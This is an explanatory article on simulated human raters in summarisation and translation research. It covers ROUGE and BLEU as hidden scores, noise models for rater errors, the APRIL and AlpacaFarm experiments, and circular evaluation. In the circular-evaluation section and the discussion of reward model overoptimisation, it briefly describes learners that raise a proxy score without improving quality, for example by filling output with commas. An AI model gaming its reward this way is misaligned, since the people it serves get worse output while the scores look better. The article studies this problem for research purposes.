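# Simulated human raters in summarisation and translation research

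## What is a simulated rater, and why use one?

A simulated rater is a computer program that judges a text-generating system's output in place of a person. Many such systems learn from human judgments. A person picks the better of two summaries of the same news story, or gives a translation three stars out of five, and the system adjusts. Collecting these judgments is slow and costs money, so researchers often run experiments with a program that supplies them instead. They also call the program a simulated oracle, a simulated user or a simulated teacher.

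Much of the early work on text concerns automatic summarisation, which condenses long texts into a short one, and machine translation, which turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. The form of summarisation that recurs in this research is extractive multi-document summarisation, in which the system receives a cluster of documents on one topic and copies out whole sentences until it reaches a length limit, typically 100 words. Neither task has a single right answer, and the number of possible answers is enormous. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) puts it at about 10^94 for a twenty-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

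Researchers traditionally train and grade summarisation and translation systems using references, which are summaries or translations written by people. Automatic metrics, usually ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations, count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference. References take a lot of human effort to produce. *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) cites a figure of 3,000 hours of human effort for one simple evaluation at the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarisation competitions.

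### Learning from ratings and preferences

A bilingual speaker can rate a translation much faster than they can write one, and a platform can collect ratings from its users for free, as Facebook did with a five-star scale beside its machine translations. But a rating gives less information than a reference translation, because it covers only the output shown and doesn't reveal a correct answer or how any other output would have been rated. Researchers call this bandit feedback. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues explain in *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* that the name comes from a gambler who pulls the arm of one slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") in each round without knowing beforehand which machine pays best.

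A person can also compare two outputs and say which is better. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s that people find this easier than giving numerical scores. But each preference contains only one bit of information, as Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) note in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, so a system usually needs a great many.

Reinforcement learning is the common way to use such feedback to improve a system. The system being trained is a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible outputs y for an input x. It samples an output, receives a reward R(y|x), and changes its parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. The goal is the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the sum of π(y|x)·R(y|x) over all outputs. In one of the algorithms that Sokolov and colleagues tested, each step compares the features of the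 sampled translation with the average features of the model's translations, and moves the parameters away from the sample. The change is larger for worse ratings and zero for a perfect rating.

The researcher can update the policy directly from preferences in the same way, one update per answer. Alternatively, the researcher can first fit a reward model, which gives every output a score r. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))), which is 1/2 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as r(y₁) rises above r(y₂). Once fitted to the recorded answers, the reward model can compute millions of rewards without further answers from raters.

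### The four parts of an experiment

Any experiment with a simulated rater has a hidden score, a response rule, a learner and a final judge. *APRIL* illustrates all four. The hidden score (U*) is a weighted sum of three ROUGE scores, computed against references that the summariser never receives. The response rule turns the hidden scores of two summaries into a preference. In the simplest case, the rater is a perfect oracle that always prefers the summary with the higher score. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych also use rules that err at a fixed rate or err more often when the two scores are close. The learner queries the rater 10 or 100 times about a cluster of documents, fits a ranking of candidate summaries to the answers, and trains a policy on that ranking. The final judge is ROUGE again, and then seven people who read summaries on three topics.

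Keeping the parts of a simulated rater separate is useful because researchers can change one without changing the others. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) kept the same hidden score and tested two response rules. One returned only which output was worse, and the other returned how much worse it was. The first rule gave better results in translation, while the second worked better for chunking, the task of marking the noun phrases in a sentence.

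Hidden scores come from three sources, the oldest of which is a metric. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) simulated a translation user by computing BLEU against references hidden from the algorithm, in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*.

A trained reward model can do the same job. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a 6-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, treated its scores as the ground truth, and used it to label training data for smaller reward models. A "gold" model like this is usually much larger than the models trained on its labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture.

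The newest source of simulated ratings is a prompted language model. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models which of two answers a person would choose. This approach replaces an explicit numerical hidden score with the general tendency of the model's choices.

| Experiment | Hidden score | Response rule | Learner | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues, translation | sentence-BLEU | higher score wins | statistical translation system | BLEU |
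| Nguyen and colleagues | sentence-BLEU | the score itself, made coarser, noisier or skewed | neural translation system | sentence-BLEU |
| Gao, Meyer and Gurevych | sum of ROUGE scores | higher score wins, with or without errors | ranking model and summariser | ROUGE, then seven people |
| Gao, Schulman and Hilton | gold reward model | higher score wins | smaller reward model and language model | the same gold model |
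| Dubois and colleagues | implicit in 13 prompted annotators | their choice, flipped a quarter of the time | several training methods | the same annotators without the flips, and crowdworkers |

### Why researchers simulate

The first reason to use a simulated rater is the cost of human ratings, which early preference-based methods can need in very large numbers. Sokolov and colleagues gave their preference learner a perfect oracle and counted the answers it needed before its performance on held-out data peaked. It needed 115,000 for one translation set-up and 1.2 million for another, half a million for sorting news articles into four classes, 4.7 million for chunking, and 9.3 million for recognising handwritten words. On most of these tasks, it was the fastest of the three algorithms compared, often by a factor of two to four.

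In the translation set-up that needed fewer answers, the learner adapted a system built for European Parliament proceedings to news commentary. It used 115,000 answers, or roughly three comparisons for each of its approximately 38,000 training sentences. The answers raised its BLEU score from 26.5 to 27.3, compared with 28.3 for a system tuned on news references. Dubois and colleagues later paid crowdworkers about $300 per thousand comparisons on a different task. At that price, the translation run would have cost about $35,000 and the handwriting run $2.8 million. Repeating a run or trying another setting would have cost extra.

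Volunteers would not have completed this, but the simulated runs exposed a problem, which other researchers, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, then attributed to two features of the algorithm. It tends to select pairs of very unequal quality, which quickly separates good outputs from bad ones but is a slow way to find the best. It also uses each answer for a single update and then discards it. Their own method stores the answers and selects pairs differently. Measured by ROUGE, its summaries after 10 answers were about as good as the older method's after 100, or better.

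The saving in human effort mattered more for summarisation than for translation. A translation system can pool answers from thousands of users, whereas what belongs in a summary depends on the reader and the topic. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych give the example of Lee Harvey Oswald, who matters much more in a summary of the Kennedy assassination than in one of Kennedy's childhood.

Simulated raters also make experiments easier to control and measure. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain these advantages most clearly in *B-Pref*, which uses simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Because a program answers at once, they could repeat each configuration ten times. They could also publish the rater for any other laboratory to reuse, and vary human failings one at a time. Starting from a rater that makes no errors, they made one version that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another that puts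 more weight on the end of a clip, and another that skips a pair when neither clip shows the desired behaviour. A real person may do all of these in one session, which makes it impossible to tell which of them hurt the learner.

The biggest attraction of a simulated rater is probably that the experimenter wrote the reward function behind its choices, and can therefore compute exactly how well the trained system does. Nobody can look up that function for a real person. Lee and colleagues divide the trained system's result by that of a system trained directly on the true reward, so a value of 1 means that learning through preferences lost nothing. Knowing the reward function also lets a researcher trace a small effect over a whole training run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton generated 100,000 comparisons to produce such curves, which require many measurements of small differences.

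### Circular evaluation

When a simulated rater's hidden score also serves as the final evaluation metric, the evaluation is circular because it measures how well the learner recovered that score. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, use sentence-BLEU to simulate an expert's ratings and average sentence-BLEU to evaluate the results. An increase in average sentence-BLEU shows that the algorithm can improve BLEU by learning from coarse and noisy ratings. It would show much the same if BLEU were unrelated to translation quality, just as a good learner would score well by filling its output with commas if the hidden score counted commas.

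This is not a problem when the question is whether a learner can reach a target despite noise, whatever the target is. That question suited Nguyen and colleagues, who presented their work as a feasibility check ahead of "a full, costly user study". But a higher score does not show that people are better served. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this as the main limitation of their own design. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, whereas a gold model cannot make that error because its score is correct by definition.

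Using a different metric as the final judge helps less than one might hope. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) study metric interference, which means using the same or related metrics to build and grade a system. In one experiment they generated 20 candidate translations from English into Chinese and kept the one that agreed best with the others according to COMET, a learned metric. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. The scores give conflicting evidence about whether the translations improved, and COMET was also used to select them.

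A second learned metric is not neutral either, since such metrics tend to share training data and architecture. Pombal and colleagues found that the distortion spreads to metrics that correlate with the one used for selection, and that it also appears in comparisons between metric scores and human scores. Language models used as judges showed the same pattern. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2 raised that judge's average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.6 to 80.8.

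Careful studies now use different metrics to select and grade outputs, and add human evaluation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric only to select translations, grades the results with five others, and adds a human evaluation for English to Japanese. The human evaluation does the most to prevent circular results, because metrics can share the same mistakes, in which case five are little better than one.

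### Testing an algorithm and training a system for people

How much circularity matters depends on what the simulated rater is for. Some researchers use one to test whether a learning algorithm handles noise and needs fewer answers than a rival. Their experiments have to rank the algorithms in the same order as experiments with real raters would. The simulated rater can be wrong about which summaries people like, provided its errors do not favour one algorithm over another and its score is about as hard to learn as human preferences. ROUGE scores many individual summaries wrongly, but an experiment that uses it may still show correctly that one method needs only a tenth as many answers as another.

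Other researchers want to train a system that people will use. That system is trained to maximise the hidden score, so it also learns any consistent error in the score. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, who had built their own simulated user from ROUGE, warn that ROUGE does not precisely reflect what readers need, and that such rewards can "severely mislead" a summariser.

A simulated rater can be reliable for comparing training methods but still work poorly as a source of training feedback. The simulator built by Dubois and colleagues ranked training methods almost exactly as human raters did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But when they trained a model on the simulator's preferences, people preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 43% of the time, compared with 44% before the training. The same method with human feedback reached 55%.

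## How does a metric such as ROUGE or BLEU become a rater?

A researcher can turn a metric into a rater by taking a dataset that has references, hiding the references from the learner, and scoring each of the learner's outputs against them. This takes only a few lines of code. Whether the scores resemble a human rater's depends mostly on what the metric counts.

### What ROUGE and BLEU count

ROUGE-n takes every sequence of n words in the reference and computes the share that also occur in the candidate, meaning the output under evaluation:

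ROUGE-n = matching n-word sequences / all n-word sequences in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. If a sequence occurs twice in the reference, the candidate needs it twice for full credit. ROUGE-SU4 is looser. It pools single words with "skip-bigrams", which are pairs of words in the same order with at most four other words between them:

ROUGE-SU4 = matching words and skip-bigrams / all words and skip-bigrams in the reference

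In this form, ROUGE measures recall, or how much of the reference the candidate covers. Simply lengthening a candidate could raise its score, so summarisation experiments usually fix the length.

BLEU measures precision, or how much of the candidate occurs in the reference. If p₁ is the share of the candidate's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its word pairs, and so on up to four words, then

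BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here B is a penalty for short translations. It equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate.

BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, in which some four-word sequences nearly always match. In a single sentence there is often no such match, and then p₄ and the whole score are zero. Sentence-BLEU avoids this by smoothing the counts. One common method adds one to both parts of the fraction for sequences of two or more words:

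pₙ = (matching sequences + 1) / (all sequences in the candidate + 1), for n = 2, 3, 4

There are several alternatives, which Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, set against one another.

Suppose the reference is "the senate did confirm the judge" and the candidate is "the senate did not confirm the judge". The candidate contains all six reference words, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.0. It lacks one of the reference's five word pairs, "did confirm", so its ROUGE-2 is 0.8. Its BLEU would be zero without smoothing, because every four-word sequence in the candidate contains "not", but is 0.50 with the smoothing above. The table compares this candidate with one that has the right meaning in different words.

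| Candidate | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 | Sentence-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the senate did not confirm the judge | opposite | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| senators approved the judge | same | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

A perfect oracle built on any of these four scores would prefer the false sentence. In a longer text, the mistake lowers the score even less. One extra "not" in a 100-word summary breaks one of about 99 word pairs, which lowers ROUGE-2 by about 0.01.

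The example also shows that the smoothing method is part of the rater, since the same sentence gets 0 or 0.50 depending on the smoothing. Papers often describe the smoothing only in an appendix or in the code, so two laboratories that both simulate users with "sentence-BLEU" may be using different raters.

### The hidden score in APRIL

A decent 100-word extract might have a ROUGE-1 of 0.40 and a ROUGE-2 of only 0.10, so in a plain sum the single words would swamp everything else. Gao and colleagues therefore divide each score by a constant in *APRIL*:

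U*(y) = ROUGE-1(y) / 0.47 + ROUGE-2(y) / 0.22 + ROUGE-SU4(y) / 0.18

The constants are roughly the highest scores an extractive summary can reach. They come from *Joint Optimization of User-desired Content in Multi-document Summaries* (P.V.S and Meyer, 2017), which looked for the sentences that maximise ROUGE-2 on DUC'04, the 2004 dataset of the Document Understanding Conferences. The resulting summaries averaged about 0.47, 0.21 and 0.18 on the three metrics. A near-perfect extract therefore gets about 1 point from each metric, for a U* of about 3. The same calculation gives a U* of 1.86 for the strongest automatic system in P.V.S and Meyer's comparison and 1.35 for a simple system that looks for distinctive words.

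If two summaries have ROUGE scores of (0.40, 0.10, 0.14) and (0.36, 0.08, 0.12), the first has a U* of 0.40/0.47 + 0.10/0.22 + 0.14/0.18 = 2.08, and the second has 1.80. A perfect oracle always picks the first, and would still always pick it if the second had 2.07.

The constants are a convenience and aren't true maxima. When Gao and colleagues later trained a summariser on U*, its average scores on DUC'04 were 0.492, 0.189 and 0.203, which give a U* of 3.03. The constants also fit only one kind of data. P.V.S and Meyer computed the corresponding upper bounds for a German dataset whose references are extracts, and got 0.848, 0.750 and 0.532. With the DUC constants, a summary at those bounds would have a U* of about 8.2, and over 40% of it would come from ROUGE-2. Anyone who reuses the formula on new data should recompute the constants, or the rater will weight the three metrics in unintended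 proportions.

In their 2019 follow-up, Gao and colleagues multiply U* by 10/3 so that it runs from 0 to about 10. One of the summaries they print scores 6.52 on this scale, although it repeats the sentence "But others see a different symbolism" twice in a row and breaks off in the middle of another sentence.

### How APRIL learns from the answers

Structured Prediction from Partial Information (SPPI), the preference learner of Sokolov and colleagues, is the older method that APRIL was designed to improve. It represents each summary y as a list of numbers φ(y) and estimates the summary's quality as the weighted sum w·φ(y), with weights w. In each round, SPPI draws a pair (y₁, y₂) with probability proportional to exp(w·φ(y₁) − w·φ(y₂)). The rater picks the better summary, and SPPI uses the answer for a single gradient step that makes wrongly ordered pairs less likely.

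APRIL separates learning what the rater likes from learning to write summaries. For each cluster of documents, it works as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 candidate summaries by picking sentences at random. Describe each by 200 numbers that record which common word pairs it contains.
2. Choose two candidates to show the rater. The most successful rule in the 2018 experiments picks the summaries about which the current ranker is least certain. It computes 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ(y))) as a rough probability that y is the best summary, and looks for values near 1/2.
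3. Record the answer, and refit a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers so far. The fit finds the weights w that make the recorded preferences most probable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget of 10 or 100 questions runs out.
5. Average the learned score with a ready-made heuristic that rewards coverage of the source documents and penalises repetition. The learned part gets a weight of 0.3 after 10 answers and 0.7 after 100.
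6. Train the summariser by reinforcement learning. It builds a summary sentence by sentence, and when it stops it receives a reward equal to the share of candidate summaries that the ranker places below its own. It does this 5,000 times, without asking the rater anything further.

Step 5 matters because, without the heuristic, none of the pair-selection methods Gao and colleagues tried beat the heuristic alone after 10 answers. Ten preferences provide only ten bits of information, which is very little for setting 200 weights.

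The choice of pairs matters too. The heuristic alone ranks the candidates with a correlation of 0.30 to their ranking by U*. Adding a perfect oracle's answers on 100 random pairs raises the correlation to only 0.38. It reaches 0.49 when SPPI's method chooses the pairs, and 0.59 when the uncertainty rule does. APRIL is also faster, taking about 2 minutes to produce a summary with 100 answers, compared with 15 for SPPI. APRIL mostly keeps its lead in summary quality when the simulated rater makes errors.

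The 2019 version also gives people less to read. Each new question keeps one summary from the previous question and adds one that differs from it as much as possible, so a person who answers ten questions reads 11 summaries. SPPI shows two new summaries per question, so the same person would read 20.

The simulation may make this design look better than it would with human raters. The ranker represents summaries by their word pairs, and the hidden score consists largely of counts of words and word pairs, so the learner has roughly the right features. A person who cared about the order of events, or about whether the summary broke off mid-sentence, would have preferences that no weighting of word pairs could reproduce. The overlap between features and score affects the absolute results more than the comparison with SPPI, because SPPI used a similar kind of model.

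### Sentence-BLEU as a rating and as a preference

In translation, the simplest simulated user rates each translation by its sentence-BLEU against a reference hidden from the learner. The learner receives only this score, such as 0.50, as bandit feedback.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated ratings alongside ratings from real people. They trained a reward estimator, a small network that predicts the rating of a new translation, on 800 English translations of sentences from German-language TED talk transcripts. Training minimises the average of (r − r̂)², where r is the given rating and r̂ is the predicted one. In the simulation, r is sentence-BLEU. With real people, r is the average of their five-point ratings, corrected for raters who are generally strict or lenient.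 The rest of the procedure is the same, so it is easy to swap one kind of rater for the other.

For preferences, Kreutzer and colleagues turn the sentence-BLEU scores s₁ and s₂ of two translations into the probability that the first is better:

Q = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with sentence-BLEU as the score. The program trains the estimator on the probability Q itself rather than on yes-or-no answers drawn at random from it. With real raters, Q is the share of them who chose the first translation.

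If sentence-BLEU runs from 0 to 1, the formula keeps all the simulated preferences fairly close to a coin toss. The two Senate sentences, with scores of 0.50 and 0.27, give a Q of 0.56. Even a perfect translation compared with a worthless one gives only 0.73, while a group of real raters can easily be unanimous and produce a Q of 1. Dividing the difference in scores by a small constant would fix this, as in the noisy raters that Gao and colleagues used.

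A program can also rate far more translations than a person would. In one simulation, Kreutzer and colleagues let the system sample five translations of each sentence and rated all of them with GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. The system's BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 32.5. It reached only 27.5 when they limited the feedback to direct sentence-BLEU ratings of the 800 logged translations. The second figure is a more realistic guide to what bandit feedback alone can do, because a real user sees only one translation and probably won't rate it.

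### One reference or several

Most translation datasets have one reference per sentence, and a rater built on it penalises every correct translation that uses other words. This is why "Senators approved the judge" loses to a false sentence. The errors are also systematic. If the translator who wrote the reference prefers long sentences or formal vocabulary, the rater will favour these in every comparison, and the learner will learn to produce them.

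Kreutzer and colleagues may have seen an effect of this when they compared their estimators' predictions for new translations with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into its reference. The estimator trained on simulated ratings did slightly better than the one trained on human ratings, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22 (negative because more edits mean a worse translation). The estimators trained on simulated and human preferences both had a correlation of −0.13. They suggest that the simulation lost its advantage with preferences because scores against a single reference are less expressive than the choices of several raters. The narrow range of Q might explain the loss equally well.

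Neither result is strong evidence of how closely BLEU matches people. The test measures distance from a reference, which favours a rater that does the same. The "human" estimator also learned largely from BLEU, because 800 ratings were too few to train it. Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 other translations with sentence-BLEU scores and drew about four in five training batches from them.

In summarisation, people disagree about what matters as well as how to phrase it. P.V.S and Meyer cite two studies in which annotators' agreement on the important content of a text had kappa values of 0.13 and 0.23, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They see this as a reason to personalise summaries, and they built their simulated user from one person's reference. Their system highlights word pairs in a draft summary and asks which are important, and the simulated user accepts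 those that occur in the reference. This represents one person's taste only crudely, because the writer of a 100-word summary has to leave out many things they would have been happy to see.

Gao and colleagues instead average the ROUGE scores over all the references for a topic. This rater is more forgiving, because a summary can earn credit for matching any of several writers, but it no longer represents any one person. Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019) reuse the U* formula in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* and note that each DUC topic in their experiments has three expert summaries with different opinions of what a good summary contains. Averaging three opinions is an odd way to test a system meant to adapt to one user.

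Their experiments on question answering go to the other extreme, using as the reference the single answer that the asker had accepted on the website Stack Exchange. The hidden score is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The accepted answer is among the candidates and matches itself perfectly, so the rater ranks it first. It ranks the other answers by how closely their wording resembles the accepted one, so an equally useful answer in different words may end up near the bottom.

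### How often people agree with the score

Researchers normally use ROUGE and BLEU to compare systems by their average scores over hundreds of outputs, which cancels out many of the errors in individual scores. When a metric is used as a simulated rater, each preference depends on the scores of just two outputs, so individual scores have to be accurate. A high correlation between average scores and average human ratings is therefore weak support for using a metric as a rater.

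The evidence for U* is weaker than its repeated use suggests. *APRIL* justifies the formula by citing a 2018 study by Zopf for a high correlation between ROUGE and human preferences over summaries. But a year later, Gao and colleagues described that study as collecting preferences between sentences. Simpson and colleagues instead cite P.V.S and Meyer for the formula's agreement with people, but P.V.S and Meyer tested their system with a simulated user.

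Gao and colleagues ran a small, direct test in their 2019 paper. They selected ten pairs of summaries by the difference in U* on the ten-point scale: four pairs differed by about 1 point, three by 3, two by 5 and one by 7. Twelve people from their university read background material on two news topics and then chose the better summary in each pair. People agreed with U* more often when the difference was larger. In one of the pairs with a difference of 5, all twelve chose the summary with the higher score, while in one with a difference of 1, seven did.

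In most experiments, the small differences matter most. The two summaries in the worked example above, with scores of 2.08 and 1.80, differ by just under 1 on the ten-point scale. The average summaries of APRIL and SPPI on DUC'04 differ by the same amount after ten answers from a perfect oracle. ROUGE can distinguish a good summary from a terrible one, but a learner that has already discarded the terrible ones needs a rater that can choose between two fairly good ones.

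Most people sometimes prefer the summary with the lower score. In a later experiment, Gao and colleagues asked seven people to compare a summary made without any feedback with one that APRIL had made from that person's own answers. On two topics, the APRIL summaries had a higher U*, the ROUGE-based score, by 1.65 and 1.08 on average, and six and five of the seven people preferred them. On the third topic, articles about John Lennon, the APRIL summaries' U* was lower by 0.75, yet four of the seven still preferred them. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between ROUGE and what the users wanted. That may well be right, but if one person had answered differently, the majority would have preferred the summary with the higher U*.

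Simpson and colleagues set their simulated rater to agree with U* in 66% of comparisons because the people in the 2019 study had agreed with it about that often. A rater that guessed would agree with U* in 50% of comparisons.

They call this figure the accuracy of the annotators, and Gao and colleagues call it the reliability of the users. Both terms imply that U* is right and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken, but one could equally call 66% the accuracy of ROUGE. Some of the five people who disagreed with the score probably misjudged the summaries, but others may have wanted something that word counts don't measure. The distinction matters for a simulation because random mistakes average out as the learner collects more answers, while a real difference between the metric and the user does not.

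## How are human errors and inconsistency simulated?

Real people misread, hesitate, lose patience and disagree with one another, whereas a perfect oracle never contradicts itself or the hidden score. Researchers usually simulate human errors and inconsistency by adding randomness to the response rule and leaving the hidden score unchanged. The choice of rule affects what an experiment can show, partly because one popular kind of noise gives the learner information that a perfect oracle does not.

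### Rules for preferences

Suppose the hidden scores of two summaries differ by a positive gap d. A response rule for preferences is then a formula for the probability that the rater picks the better summary.

| Rule | Probability of picking the better summary | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 1 | none |
| Constant noisy oracle | 1 − c/2 | c, the chance of a random answer |
| Random flip | 1 − ε | ε, the chance of a reversed answer |
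| Logistic noise oracle | 1 / (1 + exp(−d/m)) | m, the scale of the noise |
| Gaussian error | Φ(d / (√2·δ)) | δ, the standard deviation of the error in each score |

In the last row, Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x.

The constant noisy oracle answers at random with probability c. Half of those answers are right by chance, so its error rate is c/2, and the c = 0.3 in *APRIL* gives 15% errors. Flipping answers at random with probability ε is the same rule with ε = c/2, which is easy to miss when comparing papers. The *B-Pref* rater that answers wrongly 10% of the time has c = 0.2, and the *AlpacaFarm* annotators, whose choices are flipped 25% of the time, have c = 0.5.

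The logistic noise oracle errs more often the closer the two scores are. It divides the gap between them by m, which is in the same units as the hidden score. Some researchers multiply the gap by a constant instead, so a large setting can mean an erratic rater in one paper and a reliable one in another.

The Gaussian rule comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. It adds a normally distributed error to each score and then compares the results as a perfect oracle would. They use it to represent raters that are trained models with imperfect estimates of people's preferences, and they use the logistic rule for human inconsistency. In practice the two rules are hard to tell apart. At every noise rate they tested below 50%, their δ is about 1.7 times their logistic setting, which is roughly how much a normal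 curve must be widened to match a logistic one. That ratio fits a single error added to the gap between scores. With a separate error in each score, as in the table, it would be nearer 1.2. A real model's errors would be more repetitive than the Gaussian rule allows, since a model that overrates one long summary probably overrates them all.

The hidden scores of the two summaries compared in the previous section, 2.08 and 1.80, differ by 0.287 before rounding. Under m = 0.3, the better summary wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.287/0.3)) = 0.72. The table shows how the rules treat three pairs: this one, a near tie and a very unequal one.

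| Gap | c = 0.3 | m = 0.3 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.287 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The constant noisy oracle is implausibly good at near ties and implausibly bad at obvious cases. It does capture one thing that the logistic rule misses, which is the person who understands the question perfectly well and clicks the wrong button. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that can do both, though they tested each failing separately. With a slip rate of ε, its probability of picking the better option is

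p = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(−d/m))

The other rules come from robotics. One simulated rater puts more weight on the end of a clip. It multiplies the reward at each moment by 0.9 for every step that remains, so a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one. Another rater declares a tie when the gap is below a threshold. Gao, Alon and Metzler left both out of their work on text, along with the rater that skips pairs. They argue that readers don't usually judge a text by its last part and that annotators usually aren't allowed to declare ties. The second argument is about what the annotation form allows, and people still find some pairs equally good. If they have to choose anyway, their answers should look like the logistic rule at a gap of zero, which picks each text half the time.

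### How noisy is a given setting?

A constant noisy oracle has the same error rate on any data, but a logistic noise oracle's error rate depends on the pairs it compares. Gao, Alon and Metzler therefore tuned their logistic oracle on 1,000 examples, raising its setting in steps of 0.01 until the desired share of preferences contradicted the hidden score. To reach 20%, they needed a setting of 0.90 for summaries of Reddit posts but only 0.53 for an assistant's replies in conversation, because the hidden scores were spread differently. A logistic setting copied from one dataset to another can produce a much noisier or much more reliable rater than the researcher intended.

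Some researchers decide how reliable the simulated rater should be. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) sets the rater to agree with the hidden reward in about 95% of its answers. That rate is optimistic for text, since Gao, Alon and Metzler cite a study in which 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences contradicted the ones treated as correct.

### Where the logistic rule comes from

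The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people perceive each item's value with a normally distributed error and pick the item that seems more valuable. Ernst Zermelo studied a logistic version in 1929. That version is named after Bradley and Terry, who worked on it in the 1950s, and Luce extended it in 1959 to choices among more than two items.

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych took both of the noisy oracles in their summarisation research from a paper on product recommendation, *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010). Viappiani and Boutilier studied systems that show a user several products and learn from which one the user picks. They proved that the best set of products to recommend is also the most informative set to ask about. They then examined how far this result holds when users make mistakes, which they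 modelled with constant and with logistic noise.

Ten years later, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, set out two requirements for a reasonable rule. People should pick a better option more often than a worse one, and the relative chances of picking two options should stay the same when others join the list. The logistic rule meets both requirements, while constant noise meets only the first. They call the second requirement controversial, but it makes no difference when a rater chooses between two summaries, because there are no other options. As reference points, they note that a logistic rater errs just over 26% of the time when the gap equals m and less than 1% when it is five times m.

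None of this is evidence about people who read summaries. Viappiani and Boutilier needed a model of mistakes to test a theorem, and the logistic one was already common in studies of consumer choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a more theoretical justification based on the principle of maximum entropy. Among rules that give a person's choices the same average score, the logistic rule assumes the least about anything else.

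*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses logistic errors instead of random flips because psychological models of limited perception predict more mistakes between similar items. This is a good reason to make errors rarer as the gap between items grows, but a weaker reason to choose the logistic curve in particular, since many other curves rise from one half towards 1.

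### Rules for ratings

People who give numerical ratings can be vague, erratic or harsh, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote a rule to simulate each trait. Each rule takes a sentence-BLEU score s between 0 and 1 and returns the rating the translation system receives.

The first rule makes ratings coarser:

rating = round(g × s) / g

With g = 5, the rater can give six ratings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so translations that score 0.32 and 0.48 both get 0.4. With g = 1, the rater can only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Most sentence-BLEU scores are closer to 0 than to 1, so the highest ratings are rare.

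The second rule makes ratings erratic by drawing each one from a normal distribution with mean s and variance λσ(s)². To choose σ, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 machine translations from WMT, an annual translation competition. Several workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk had rated each translation after reading it beside a reference. Nguyen and colleagues treated the workers' average as the true rating and measured how far individual ratings strayed from it. The workers agreed about terrible and excellent translations and disagreed about the ones in the middle, so two straight lines described the spread reasonably well. On a scale from 0 to 100, they are

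σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 if s is below 50, and σ(s) = 67 − 0.67s otherwise

A translation with an average rating of 50 could easily get individual ratings between 20 and 80. Setting λ to 1 reproduces the spread of the workers' ratings, and other values shrink or enlarge it.

The third rule makes the rater harsh or generous:

rating = s^ρ

A harsh rater has a ρ above 1. With ρ = 4, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008, and with ρ = 0.25 it becomes 0.74.

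The variance rule is based on more human data than most simulated noise, but it transfers poorly from human ratings to BLEU. An average human rating of 27 out of 100 means that people thought the translation was bad, whereas a translation with a sentence-BLEU of 0.27 may be good and merely use different words from the reference. The rule still gives it the spread that people showed for bad translations. At that score σ is about 17, so roughly 6% of the simulated ratings would fall below zero unless the program cut them off.

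Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule gives any two translations with the same score the same spread, although real raters probably disagree more about some sentences than others. They also present the rule as a model of experts, but the workers who supplied the data were not experts.

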